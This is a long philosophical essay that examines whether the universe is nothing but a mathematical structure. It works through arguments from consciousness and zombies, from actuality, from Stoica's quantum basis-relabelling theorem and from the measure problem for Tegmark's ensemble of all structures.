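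If we compare the universe to a film, the passage of time would be like running the film through a projector. The people in each frame remember the earlier frames but not the later ones, so they will say that time is passing even if the film is still in its can. If the projector stopped for a year between two frames, nobody in the film would notice. So if the passage of time is something more than the order of events, it leaves no trace in anyone's memory.

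Stoica argues on similar grounds that mathematics can describe memory and everything else about time except perhaps our feeling that it flows. He treats that feeling as part of what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why physical processes come with any experience. If Stoica is right, we would need to add the passage of time to the structure only if we also had to add experience.

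### Intrinsic nature

Physicists define mass by how things accelerate and attract one another, and charge by how charged things push and pull. These definitions describe what the properties do, and many philosophers think that whatever does these things must also have a nature of its own. Russell added that we do know the nature of one thing, our own experience. According to *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025), he believed that the physical and the mental were two ways of approaching the same events. If he was right, it would be less mysterious how light waves could produce an experience of colour, because experience would not be an entirely different kind of thing from its causes.

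Philosophers call the modern version of this view Russellian monism. *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024) sets out a typical argument for it. Physics describes how things relate but not their intrinsic properties, and experience gives us access to at least some of the intrinsic properties of our brains. It is therefore natural to suppose that other physical things have similar properties. Electrons may have, instead of experiences, simpler properties that produce experiences when combined in the right way, a view known as panprotopsychism. Its supporters have to explain how these properties combine, and the paper tries to do so using quantum mechanics.

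This view is appealing because it seems to address both Newman's objection and the hard problem with a single idea. But intrinsic natures would not affect physical records. As with the reversed charges, swapping the natures of two kinds of particle would not change any instrument's reading, and a defender of the identity claim can say that it would change nothing at all.

*Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (2025) suggests a compromise, based on work in quantum physics. Viewed from outside, the world has no intrinsic properties, only "modal" structure, which concerns what can or must happen as well as what does. Viewed from inside, some properties at least appear to have a nature of their own. The paper argues that this position escapes the standard form of Newman's objection, because a modal relation is more than a set of pairs. The position resembles Tegmark's contrast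 between the inside and outside views, although a modal structure need not be purely mathematical. But if the natures only appear to exist, we still have to explain how a world made of structure can contain appearances.

### Consciousness and the zombie problem

Consciousness differs from the other candidates because we seem to know about it directly. You don't need to examine your nerves to know that you are in pain. If structure alone could not contain pain, your headache would show that the world is more than structure. In *What makes you an observer?*, Stoica (2025) uses a theorem about memory and knowledge to reach the same conclusion, and says that an essence beyond structure metaphorically breathes fire into an observer.

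Chalmers made philosophical zombies famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). A zombie is physically identical to a conscious person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. He argued that zombies are possible because we can coherently conceive of them, and that consciousness must therefore be something beyond the physical facts. Here we need only a structural duplicate, a pattern with the same relations as you but no experience.

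Your duplicate would have patterns corresponding to your nerves, your memories and the movements of your mouth. If you said "I have a terrible headache", it would produce the same sentence. It would also insist that it was conscious. These reports are therefore equally probable with or without experience, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If consciousness is what a bare structure lacks, then nothing anyone says about consciousness is evidence that it is present.

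You could deny that the duplicate would say the same things. Perhaps consciousness affects the brain, so that some neurons fire when they wouldn't under the ordinary laws of physics. Neuroscientists could look for such firings, but so far nobody has found any. Even if somebody did, the influence would have a pattern, and the defender would add that pattern to the structure. A Russellian monist holds instead that experience is the intrinsic nature of the brain processes that cause your reports, so it has effects without breaking any physical law. But processes with the same relations and a different nature would cause the same reports.

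Chalmers replies that the evidence is the experience, not the report. When your head hurts, you don't infer the pain from hearing yourself complain. Your duplicate complains too but has no pain, so it lacks your evidence. This reply rejects the first premise of the argument from equal likelihoods, that structure fixes all the evidence.

The table compares three hypotheses about someone whose brain, or corresponding pattern, is in the state that goes with a headache. It gives the probability of each piece of evidence under each hypothesis, assuming that a person in this state always reports a headache.

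| Evidence | Physical world with experience | Bare structure without experience | Bare structure with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a headache" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The headache itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the evidence is the headache itself, it refutes the second hypothesis completely. You couldn't publish this result, because other people would receive only your report. But each of them could repeat the test in private.

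A sceptic may doubt that the test works even in private. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right when the room is at 20 degrees, but its reading is no evidence of the temperature. Similarly, the processes that make you believe you are conscious have the same structure as those that make your duplicate insist that it is, so they don't seem to depend on the difference between you. Chalmers can answer that a thermometer has only its reading, whereas you also have the pain. He and the sceptic disagree about whether your belief rests on the pain or would have formed without it. People who think nothing could be more certain than a present pain will find the sceptic's comparison absurd.

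Even if the private test works, it doesn't refute the identity claim. Someone who thinks we are part of a mathematical structure will hold the third hypothesis, that certain structures have experiences. The blog post on time allows that consciousness may be what it feels like to be a certain mathematical object. On that view, a headache is as probable as in a physical world, so the ratio is 1 again. The critic needs a separate argument that no structure could have experiences by itself.

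The same post uses the example of a function that describes how good or bad each state feels. We could exchange pleasure and pain and leave the function the same, so the post concludes that the mathematics doesn't determine which is which. But pleasure and pain have different roles, since people seek one and avoid the other. If we exchange the roles too, the structure changes. If we exchange only the feelings, we get people who ask for more cake and call it delicious even though eating it is agony. A defender of the view that the universe is a mathematical structure can deny that this is a real possibility. But this case is harder to dismiss than the reversed charges, because we seem to know the nature of pain, not just suppose that it must have one.

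### Knowing that one is actual

Philosophers have faced a similar problem about possible worlds. Lewis believed that every possible world exists and is as concrete as ours, including worlds where donkeys talk. He thought "actual" works like "here". When we call our world actual, we mean only that it is the one we are in, and people in other worlds can truly say the same of theirs.

Bricker (2006), in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds*, agrees with Lewis that other worlds exist but thinks actuality is a special property that merely possible worlds lack. Lewis had argued that, if so, we could never know we had it. Bricker sets out Lewis's argument in steps.

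1. Other possible worlds contain people whose experiences and other evidence exactly match mine.
2. Actuality is an absolute property, which I have and some of those people lack.
3. So none of my evidence rules out that I am merely possible.

Therefore I do not know that I am actual.

Lewis thought it obvious that we do know this, so he rejected the second premise. "Unactualized dollars buy no less unactualized bread," he wrote. The argument is stronger than the zombie problem in one way. The merely possible people have experiences as well as reports, so we can't answer the argument by saying that experience itself is the evidence. Bricker calls the suggestion that they are all zombies a "desperate response". A merely possible world might differ from ours by one electron in a distant galaxy, and he sees no reason why that should remove consciousness from everybody in it.

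Bricker's first reply is that people who believe in sets have the same problem, because they need to explain how they know that they aren't sets themselves. You might say that you have a mass of 65 kilograms and no set has any mass, but Bricker answers that we don't know this about sets. Perhaps a set inherits the properties of its members, in which case the set of all your atoms also has a mass of 65 kilograms, and has your location and your thoughts, including the question of whether it is a set. We could stipulate that sets have no mass, but someone could then ask how you know that you aren't a set-like thing that does.

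Bricker's example doesn't answer Butterfield's argument that the universe can't be a pure structure because it has mass and charge. The example needs physical members from which the set can inherit its mass. A pure mathematical structure has no such members, and Bricker allows that sets built from nothing but the empty set may have no location. His example shows that a set might be able to have mass, but not that mass could come from relations alone.

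His main reply is that we know we are actual because of how the concept works. We use "water" for the stuff in our own rivers and seas, but being water isn't relative to us, because that stuff is H₂O wherever it occurs. Similarly, "actual" applies to me and to anything of the same fundamental kind as me, and belonging to that kind isn't relative to me. So I can be certain that I am actual without any evidence.

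But the merely possible people also say "I am actual". On one version of Bricker's view, there are two basic kinds of thing, each with its own special property. The possible people's word "actual" then refers to their own kind, and they speak truly. On the version he prefers, only actual things have a special property, so the possible people's word refers to nothing and they are deceived. To explain why he isn't deceived too, Bricker says that knowledge sometimes depends on having the right perspective, as well as the right evidence and reasoning. He claims to have a perspective that they lack, although no argument could persuade them of this. Bricker calls this "epistemic chauvinism" and accepts it, but he expects that many readers will reject his theory instead.

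### From actual to physical

We can apply Lewis's argument to our question by replacing the merely possible people with patterns in a mathematical structure. Suppose a structure isomorphic to our universe exists and contains a pattern isomorphic to you. Suppose also that you are physically real and the pattern is merely mathematical. If the pattern has all your evidence, your evidence can't show that you are physically real.

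The argument is weakest in assuming that the pattern has any evidence. Lewis's merely possible people have flesh, mass and headaches, but on the description claim, a merely mathematical pattern has none of these. A critic of Tegmark can therefore say that patterns have no experience, which is more plausible than saying the same of merely possible people. Being abstract might well affect whether you are conscious, whereas a single distant electron seems irrelevant. If patterns have no experience, the critic's own experience gives her a private reason to believe that she is more than a pattern.

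The argument is much stronger against someone who thinks structure is enough for experience. Many people believe that anything organised like a brain would be conscious, whatever it was made of, and some say a simulated person would have experiences even if nobody ran the simulation. Suppose someone who thinks structure is enough also believes that mathematical structures exist and that only some of them are physically real. She then has to accept that some patterns that aren't physically real have exactly her experiences, and she has no evidence that she isn't one of them.

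She could avoid this problem by agreeing with Tegmark that the patterns are as real as she is, or with Field that there are no mathematical objects, and so no patterns to worry about. She could also hold, as Kanai and Ma do, that a structure must be physically realised to be conscious. But then experience requires something besides structure, and she is in the same position as the critic who says that mere patterns feel nothing.

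We can also give Bricker's main reply. If "physical" means "of the same fundamental kind as me", then I know that I am physical, just as I know that I am actual. But I could be certain that I am physical and still not know whether being physical is anything more than being part of a mathematical structure. People likewise knew there was water in their rivers long before they knew that water was H₂O.

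## Whether our knowledge of the outside world refutes the view that structure is everything

According to the argument from equal likelihoods, nobody inside the universe could find evidence that it is more than a structure. Some writers think we already have such evidence, because our memories match the world around us. Suppose that anything with the structure of an observer is an observer. We can read the same physical events in countless ways, and on many of these readings there is someone with your memories in surroundings that don't fit them. If you were equally likely to be any of these people, you should expect your kitchen to be nothing like the one you remember. But it is just as you remember it, so these writers conclude that having the right structure isn't enough to make something an observer.

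### Rocks and dust

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, realises every finite automaton, a machine that, like Moore's, has finitely many states. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, compares this with John Searle's claim that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor. Both claims threaten the view that having a mind consists of running the right computation, because if they are true, a rock has the same functional organisation as a person.

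Suppose we want a rock to run an automaton that alternates between states A and B for four minutes. The rock is exposed to changing heat, light and gravity, so it never returns to exactly the same state. Call its states in the four minutes r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, and define

A = "r₁ or r₃" and B = "r₂ or r₄".

By these definitions, the rock goes through the states A, B, A, B. With a longer list, it would go through the states of any program.

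Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails. He objects that states such as "r₁ or r₃" are arbitrary combinations. He also argues that a real computation must behave correctly in situations that don't arise, which is why the cup of tea failed Kanai and Ma's test. Putnam's list doesn't meet this requirement because, like a recording of a machine, it covers only what actually happened.

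Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker result. Over a finite time, every open system implements an automaton's trace, the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that experience depends only on what actually happens. Chalmers's answer makes experience depend partly on what would have happened, but it is a little odd that something that never happens could determine whether a system has experiences.

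Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) takes this idea further. A computer calculates the moments of a simulated man's life out of order, and he counts to ten without noticing anything unusual. If the order and place of the calculations don't matter, perhaps the computer doesn't matter either. According to the novel's "dust theory", events scattered through space and time like dust already contain every moment of his life, along with every other possible life.

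In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan gives a reason to doubt the theory he invented. If every arrangement of the dust that contained observers were real, far more arrangements would surround their observers with chaos than with uniform laws. He writes that "the universe we live in is more coherent than the Dust Theory demands", but admits that he has never been able to say precisely why the theory dissatisfies him.

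### One state, many kitchens

Stoica has developed a similar argument into a theorem about quantum physics. Physicists represent the state of a closed system, such as the universe, by an arrow of length one in a space with a huge number of dimensions. The Hamiltonian, H, determines how the arrow turns over time. One such arrow is much like any other until we say which directions in the space stand for which arrangements of particles. A choice of directions is called a basis, and we need one before we can say that the arrow represents a world with a red apple in it.

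In a proof in *Are observers reducible to structures?*, Stoica (2024) keeps the arrow and the Hamiltonian the same but changes which directions stand for positions.

1. A change of basis S leaves the laws in the same form if SH = HS, and infinitely many changes satisfy this condition.
2. In some of the new bases, the universe appears to contain a structure exactly like a given observer, memories included, but in a different environment.
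3. These environments are uniformly distributed, so the memories match them no more often than random guesses would.
4. If structure were enough to make an observer, all these structures would be observers, and a typical observer would know nothing about the outside world.

Therefore, since we do know about the outside world, structure is not enough.

Stoica's *What makes you an observer?* gives the example of a woman who believes there is a red apple on her kitchen table. She can walk into the kitchen and check. But some of the bases that contain someone with her brain and her belief have a green or pink apple on the table, and others have no apple at all. The arrow and the Hamiltonian are the same in every case, which makes this different from ordinary ignorance. If she owned a red apple and a pink one and a friend took one, she might not know which was left, but there would be a physical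 difference between the two possibilities.

Stoica answers the objection that the apple is still red whichever basis we use by arguing that an observer's own structure determines what her words refer to. A relabelled observer has relabelled eyes, so by "red" she means relabelled redness, and the thing on her table may not have it. In *Sentient observers and the ontology of spacetime*, Stoica (2024) considers only bases in which the property has a definite value, and claims that this can be any value the property allows. He also extends the theorem to classical physics, using changes of coordinates like the ones Jannes applied to oscillators.

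Suppose the woman checks ten memories. If memory were useless, each would have an even chance of being right, and the probability that all ten are right would be 1 in 1,024. If memory is reliable, that probability is close to 1, so ten successful checks favour reliable memory by a likelihood ratio of about 1,000.

However, her belief that she made ten successful checks is itself a memory, and some relabelled observers would have the same memory without having checked anything. The argument is therefore more convincing as a reduction to absurdity. If our memories contained no information about the world, we would have no reason to believe the quantum physics in Stoica's proof. He says this "would make science impossible".

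### Changing the apple but not the memory

Step 2 requires a change of basis that gives the observer a different apple but the same memory. For this, Stoica relies on a lemma from *The prince and the pauper* (Stoica, 2023) about Edward, an investor who bases his decisions on quantum measurements. One result makes him rich and the opposite result makes him poor. The lemma provides a change of basis that keeps the Hamiltonian the same but turns the rich Edward's world into the poor Edward's.

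The measurement in the lemma works like a needle on a dial. Let a be +1 for a red apple and −1 for a green one, and let x be the needle's position, which starts at 0. Looking at the apple moves the needle by a:

x becomes x + a.

If we reverse the signs of both a and x, the rule keeps its form. A red apple with the needle at +1 becomes a green apple with the needle at −1, so the record still matches the apple. Reversing only the sign of a makes the record wrong, but it also changes the rule to "x becomes x − a", which is a different law. The lemma reverses both signs, so it turns a rich Edward who knows he is rich into a poor Edward who knows he is poor, not into one who wrongly thinks he is rich.

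The same problem arises for things other than needles. The Hamiltonian includes the interactions through which an observer sees and touches things. A change of basis that preserved those interactions and left her own quantities alone would have to preserve everything she could detect through them, including the colour of the apple. That leaves less freedom than Stoica suggests when he writes that there "seems" to be plenty of freedom to change the quantities outside an observer while leaving hers alone.

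Other changes of basis mix the observer's particles with the rest of the world, and some may produce someone like her in the wrong surroundings. *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio, 2025) helps to show which surroundings are possible. A change of basis that preserves the Hamiltonian can turn one quantum state into another only if both have the same share in each energy level. For example, a kitchen with an extra apple has extra energy, so there would have to be less energy somewhere else. In a universe much larger than the observer, many wrong surroundings are probably still possible, but it is too strong to say that all surroundings are equally available.

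Moving the whole universe forward or backward in time also preserves the Hamiltonian, so in some of these bases the present state looks like the age of the dinosaurs or the distant future. Suppose the universe has finitely many energy levels, all different and with no simple numerical relations between them. Picking one of these changes of basis at random is then equivalent to picking a random moment in an endless history. In such a history, most observers with your memories would be Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, exist briefly, and remember things that never happened.

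Stoica makes this comparison too. Cosmologists often say our memories are reliable because the universe began in a highly ordered state. He replies that this doesn't help, because the same state looks disordered in most other bases. If he is right, someone who thinks structure is enough has to worry about Boltzmann brains even if the universe ends long before any could form.

### Are the relabelled patterns observers?

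Chalmers's requirement about unrealised situations rules out Putnam's rock but not Stoica's patterns, because a change of basis relabels every state the universe could have been in, including those it never goes through, and the laws keep their form. For example, if the relabelled apple had been somewhere else, relabelled light would have reached the relabelled eyes from there.

His objection to arbitrary combinations is more promising. A relabelled position might combine the positions and momenta of particles that are light years apart, and it seems wrong to call that a position. Stoica can answer that the relabelled observers would say the same about our positions. If the arrow and the Hamiltonian are all there is, nothing favours our opinion over theirs.

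Another possible reply is that a brain at a single moment is not an observer. Your memory of an apple is a memory partly because an apple caused it. If we count such causes as part of an observer's structure, the relabelled woman has a different structure from the original, because no red apple caused her belief. Stoica lets the observer include the room she is in, but we could also include her whole past. Tegmark gave a similar reply about coins and switches, which stop being isomorphic when we include enough of their relations.

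Many people think that what you experience now depends only on what is happening in your brain now. If they are right, the relabelled woman has the same experiences as the original, whether or not we call her beliefs memories. So even if we accept this reply, we still need a reason to think that we aren't in her position.

### Counting the observers

Stoica also needs a measure for counting the environments. He argues that it must be uniform, because any other measure would break the symmetry of the state space and introduce a preferred basis "by a sleight of hand".

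Stoica's proof assumes that the state space has infinitely many dimensions, and in that case there is no uniform probability measure over the possible states. Such a measure would give every direction in a basis the same average share of the arrow. The shares have to add up to one, but infinitely many equal shares add up to zero or infinity. He could approximate the space with a finite number of dimensions. He could also consider only the changes of basis that preserve the Hamiltonian, since there is a uniform measure over these in some cases.

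Even a well-defined uniform measure specifies only how common each kind of environment is. To conclude that your memories are probably wrong, you also have to assume that you should reason as if you had been picked at random from a collection of bases, though nobody picked you that way. Egan's argument relies on the same assumption. Without it, you could be confident that you weren't a deceived observer however many of them there were, much as Bricker is confident that he is actual. But anyone who rejects the assumption needs another way to work out what an observer should expect.

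### Does quantum theory pick out its own basis?

The relabelled observers would not be a problem if the arrow and the Hamiltonian alone determined which quantities are positions. The physicists Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh have proposed that these two things completely describe the world and that everything else, including space, emerges from them. This view is called Hilbert-space fundamentalism, after the mathematical space that contains the arrow. *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (Stoica, 2021) argues that any physically relevant structure that emerges from them is not unique. Published replies have concentrated on this theorem, not on Stoica's argument about observers.

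Much of the debate is about how to divide the universe into parts. In 2019 Jordan Cotler, Geoffrey Penington and Daniel Ranard studied Hamiltonians in which only a few parts interact at a time. They showed that, for almost all of these Hamiltonians, every division with such limited interactions gives the Hamiltonian the same form. For the proof, they assumed that at least one Hamiltonian with this property exists, which they supported with numerical simulations.

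Soulas and colleagues explain that other physicists misread this result, which picks out a class of divisions rather than a single one. Parts are entangled if one can't describe the state of each separately. The parts may be entangled in one division and not in another, even though the Hamiltonian looks the same in both. If physicists built space out of these parts, different divisions could give differently shaped spaces.

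Soulas and colleagues nevertheless think Stoica's theorem is too strong. They point out that if we change the arrow, the Hamiltonian and the division together, every prediction stays the same, so we have only described the same physics differently. Stoica's method changes the arrow along with the division, so it doesn't show that one fixed arrow allows several divisions.

They also construct a rule that selects a single division. The entanglement entropy of a part measures how strongly it is entangled with the rest. The rule specifies this entropy for every part, both in the actual state and in every other state that one can construct from it using the Hamiltonian. At most one division has all the specified entropies. The rule works if the energy levels are all different and the state has a nonzero component at each level.

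Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replies that the original paper builds its answer into its assumptions. The paper's rule needs an infinite list of numbers, and he says one could equally claim that the masses of particles "emerge" once somebody has specified them.

Stoica also objects that a fixed rule would keep the amount of entanglement constant, although experiments show that it changes. Today's arrow and Hamiltonian are isomorphic to yesterday's, so the rule would relate the division to the arrow in the same way on both days. Soulas and colleagues could use a different list for each moment or apply the rule at only one chosen moment, but Stoica thinks that either choice amounts to adding the division as an extra ingredient.

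His is a good objection to the claim that the arrow and the Hamiltonian are enough, because the list of entropies contains information that neither of them does. But the list is also mathematical, so the dispute so far is about how much structure the universe has, not whether it has anything besides structure.

Other researchers are still looking for ways a familiar world could emerge. Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues (2026), in *Causality from the spectrum*, extend the search from local interactions to the order of causes and effects. Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, keep the Hamiltonian fixed and look for several divisions that each contain nearly classical objects. If observers lived in more than one such division, we might not know which was ours. But this would be a much smaller problem than Stoica's, because all those observers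 might have reliable memories of their own surroundings.

### Making the preferred quantities part of the structure

Tegmark can accept that the arrow and the Hamiltonian are not enough, because the identity claim doesn't specify which structure the universe is. It could be a richer one that also identifies which quantities are positions. Four points with no relations between them have 24 symmetries, one for each way of rearranging them. If we put the points in order, the only remaining symmetry leaves every point where it is. Similarly, if the structure includes the positions, most of Stoica's changes of basis are no longer symmetries of it. In *The prince and the pauper*, Stoica himself says that one can complete the description by adding the observables and the division into parts, which are mathematical objects.

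In his later work he denies that this solves the problem. The relabelled quantities still exist, because they are functions of the original positions and momenta, just as having two apples and another three means having five. He thinks calling some quantities fundamental is as arbitrary as preferring the numbers 2 and 3 to 5 and 6. He also doesn't think it would help to discover a hidden structure that singled out our positions. Such a structure would be useless if we couldn't detect it, and if we could, we would include it in a new theory with symmetries of its own.

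But a structure can include one relation and leave out others definable on the same elements. The four points could be put in 24 different orders, but the ordered set has only one of them. Newman's objection relied on the same freedom to define new relations, and a defender can answer both objections by saying that the relations are part of the universe. A new theory need not have many symmetries either. The whole numbers in their usual order, starting from zero, have only the trivial symmetry.

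Tegmark would also have to say that only patterns in the preferred quantities are observers. Two patterns could then be isomorphic and only one of them conscious, so Stoica would be right that a pattern's internal structure is not enough to make it conscious. But the two patterns would still differ in how they relate to the preferred quantities, and that difference is part of the structure of the universe. The argument therefore counts more against the view that whether a pattern is conscious doesn't depend on what it is a pattern in than against the claim that the universe is a mathematical structure.

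### An intrinsic ingredient or a privileged basis

Stoica draws the stronger conclusion that something intrinsic, beyond all structure, makes the observers in one basis sentient, and that the isomorphic patterns in other bases are zombies. The basis is unique except for changes that make no physical difference, such as moving the origin of the coordinates. He stresses that he reaches this conclusion from physics, not from reflection on what experience is like.

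However, an intrinsic ingredient doesn't explain why our memories are reliable. If the ingredient were equally likely to belong to any of the bases that contain observers with our memories, it would probably belong to one in which those memories were wrong, since they are wrong in most of these bases. The probability that our memories match the world would be just as low as if all the patterns were conscious, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.

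To get a better result, Stoica has to add that the ingredient belongs to a basis in which the world is orderly. But Tegmark can add that the world is orderly in terms of the preferred quantities, and then both views lead us to expect reliable memories. So even if the rest of the argument works, it supports only the claim that a basis is privileged, and either an intrinsic nature or a richer structure could make it so.

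Tegmark's claim that every mathematical structure exists makes this problem harder for him, because it implies that a structure also exists for each of the other choices of preferred quantities. A universe with our arrow and relabelled positions is isomorphic to one with ordinary positions and a different arrow. The relabelled observers therefore exist as ordinary inhabitants of other universes with the same laws as ours. Someone who believes only that our universe is a structure can ignore them, but someone who believes that all structures exist needs a measure on which an observer is likely to have reliable memories.

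## Testing the claim that every mathematical structure exists

Tegmark thinks anyone who accepts the identity claim must also accept the ensemble claim, that every mathematical structure exists physically. He also thinks the ensemble claim makes some observations more probable than others, which the identity claim doesn't do by itself.

### From one structure to all of them

The physicist John Wheeler asked why, if we found equations that described the universe perfectly, it would be those equations and not others. Tegmark answers that the other equations describe universes that also exist. Otherwise, he argues, reality would contain "a fundamental, unexplained ontological asymmetry" between the structures that physically exist and those that don't. He calls the ensemble of all these universes "compulsory" because mathematical structures exist without being created or located anywhere, and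 if a universe is nothing more than a structure, each of them is a universe.

This argument needs more than the identity claim.

1. Our universe is a mathematical structure.
2. All other mathematical structures exist as well.
3. Any structure that exists is physical in the same sense as ours.

Therefore every mathematical structure exists physically.

In *The universal theory of structure*, Hamlin (2025) separates these premises. He accepts the conclusion but derives the many universes from a separate theory about mathematics, which holds that structures exist in their own right, whether or not anything has them. He uses "physical" the way Lewis uses "actual", so a structure is physical from the point of view of the observers inside it.

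Someone could accept the identity claim and reject the second premise. She would say that our universe is the only structure, and that mathematicians who study others are describing things that don't exist. She would have no answer to Wheeler's question, but some questions may have no answer. She could also reject the third premise by saying that only certain structures, such as finite ones, are physical. Tegmark similarly suggests that only computable structures exist, although he suspects that the others are too poorly defined to exist even mathematically.

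His argument does rule out the position that two structures both exist but only one is physical, with no feature of their relations explaining why. The physical one would then have to have something besides its relations, which the identity claim denies.

Tegmark also argues that the whole ensemble is simpler than any typical member. Most million-digit numbers take about a million digits to specify, but a very short program can list all the whole numbers. He says that specifying the ensemble takes no information, because it has no adjustable parameters. However, you can't use a theory on which everything exists to predict what you will see unless you also specify which structure you are in. Tegmark compares this extra information to a telephone number, and for a complicated universe the number would be long.

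The physicist Don Page called the ensemble claim "logical nonsense" because structures can contradict each other. For example, a structure with spacetime and a structure without it can't both describe reality. Tegmark replies that structures aren't statements, so they can't contradict each other. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface and to more than that on a sphere, but both surfaces can exist because each theorem is only about its own surface. Page also insisted that a single structure must describe ultimate reality. Tegmark can almost agree, since he can treat any finite number of structures as unconnected parts of a larger one. Combining all of them is harder, because a structure that contained every structure would have to contain itself.

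Other critics object that if everything exists, there must be a universe with an omnipotent God, who could then enter ours. Tegmark answers that we can imagine many things that don't correspond to any mathematical structure. Besides, separate structures have no relations to one another, so nothing in one could enter another.

### The probability of an observation

If every structure exists, every possible observation happens to somebody. The probability that someone measures a given value is then 1 for any possible value, so no measurement could count against the ensemble claim. To test the claim, we need the probability that you will measure that value. Tegmark gets this probability by assuming that you are a typical observer, which Egan and Stoica also assume. The identity claim alone doesn't imply a collection of universes in which you could be typical.

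Let w(S) be the weight of a structure S, N(S) the number of observers in it, and N(S, E) the number who observe E. Then

P(E | ensemble) = sum of w(S) × N(S, E) ÷ sum of w(S) × N(S),

where both sums run over all structures. A lifeless structure adds nothing to either sum, so the result can differ greatly from what is common among structures in general. Butterfield, in *The Multiverse* (2026), similarly distinguishes between explaining a value by showing that it is typical and explaining it by showing that observers are likely to find it even though it isn't.

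The obvious choice is to give every structure the same weight. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber thought Tegmark had done this in 1998, and objected that infinitely many equal weights, like the equal shares in Stoica's proof, can't add up to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* (2025) includes a version of the problem. Suppose you could pick two whole numbers at random, with every number equally likely. Whatever the first number was, almost all numbers are larger, so you should be certain that the second will be larger. But if you had looked at the second number first, you would have been certain that the first was larger.

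The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin raised a related objection in his book *Many Worlds in One* (2006). Complicated structures far outnumber simple ones, so a typical structure should be enormous and ugly, but the laws of our universe seem simple. For example, about 2.1 million strings of bits have 20 bits or fewer, and only about 2,000 of these have 10 bits or fewer. If each string described a different structure and all had equal weight, those longer than 10 bits would have 99.9% of the weight.

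Tegmark's 2007 paper suggests giving a description of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The description 101, for example, has a weight of 1/8. The weights add up to no more than 1 as long as no description is also the beginning of a longer one. This answers Schmidhuber's objection. It may also answer Vilenkin's, because each extra bit halves a structure's weight.

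### Which language?

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in. Suppose only two structures contain observers, with the same number in each. The strength of gravity is constant in one and drifts in the other. The table gives the length of each structure's description in two languages.

| Structure | Bits in language 1 | Weight | Bits in language 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
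| Constant gravity | 4 | 1/16 | 7 | 1/128 |
| Drifting gravity | 6 | 1/64 | 5 | 1/32 |

In language 1, the probability that an observer finds constant gravity is

(1/16) ÷ (1/16 + 1/64) = 0.8.

In language 2, it is

(1/128) ÷ (1/128 + 1/32) = 0.2.

Suppose a rival hypothesis gives constant gravity a probability of 0.5, and physicists find that gravity is constant. The likelihood ratio is 1.6 in language 1, which favours the ensemble claim, and 0.4 in language 2, which counts against the claim.

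Computer scientists often treat the choice of language as unimportant, because a program can translate one language into another. If the translator is 100 bits long, switching languages lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most 100 bits. That is a small difference for a long program, but it can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points out that we could design a language in which the single bit 1 stands for the whole Harry Potter universe. Most observers should then expect to live there. Calling such a language unnatural requires a standard of naturalness that doesn't depend on any language.

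Aaronson asks what fraction of the ensemble consists of worlds that contain only a single cube. To answer, we have to decide whether a cube needs faces or only edges and corners, and whether two programs that describe the same cube describe one world or two. Tegmark admits that there is no obvious right way to encode structures. Vilenkin asks who determines the weights given to structures, and suspects that a weighting rule would be a further mathematical structure, although the ensemble is supposed to include all of them already.

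The ensemble claim makes predictions only when we combine it with a measure. If a prediction fails, a defender can keep the claim and change the measure.

### Counting infinitely many observers

The formula also assumes that each structure has a finite number of observers. Cosmologists faced the problem of counting infinitely many observers before anyone applied it to mathematical structures. According to the theory of inflation, the early universe expanded extremely fast for a short time. In many versions of the theory, this expansion always continues somewhere and keeps producing new regions, each of which is effectively a whole universe to its inhabitants. Every kind of region then occurs infinitely often, and the fraction of each kind depends on the order in which we count. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third are if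 we list the same numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on.

Cosmologists call this the measure problem. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes it as the main new puzzle that the multiverse creates. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) discusses a model with three kinds of region. The kind we should expect to live in depends on our view of the measure problem. The paper reports that the problem "has not been fully solved", although most approaches lead to similar conclusions.

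Tegmark says that the problem can hardly be a decisive objection to the ensemble of all structures, since nobody has solved it for inflation either. This is a fair point, but cosmologists can at least compare regions by their volume or by when they formed, whereas separate structures share no space or time. Agreement between several measures for inflation therefore gives little reason to expect agreement between measures for mathematical structures.

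The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that the ensemble claim makes it impossible to learn from experience. For every world like ours, another is identical until one second from now and then turns to jelly. Both kinds of world contain infinitely many people, and we can pair them off one to one, so neither group is larger. Astral Codex Ten replies that this reasoning would give you an even chance of being the tallest person in your world, since an infinite universe also contains infinitely many tallest people. You would then have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding none of ten such titles, yet nearly everyone holds none. Anyone who believes in infinitely many observers, whether or not they accept Tegmark's claim, therefore needs a measure that doesn't just compare the sizes of infinite sets.

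The reply is good, but it doesn't tell us which measure to use. Simplicity weights would help with the jelly, because a world with an exception to its laws takes longer to describe. If the exception needs 20 extra bits, the weight falls by a factor of about a million. But there are very many possible exceptions, and their combined weight depends on how few bits it takes to introduce one in the description language.

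### Boltzmann brains

The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann wondered why the world is so orderly, when disordered arrangements of matter are far more common. The order could have arisen by chance if atoms moved at random for long enough. But a single brain with false memories, called a Boltzmann brain, is much more likely to form this way than an entire world. If our experiences came from chance fluctuations, we should therefore expect to be such brains and to fall apart almost at once.

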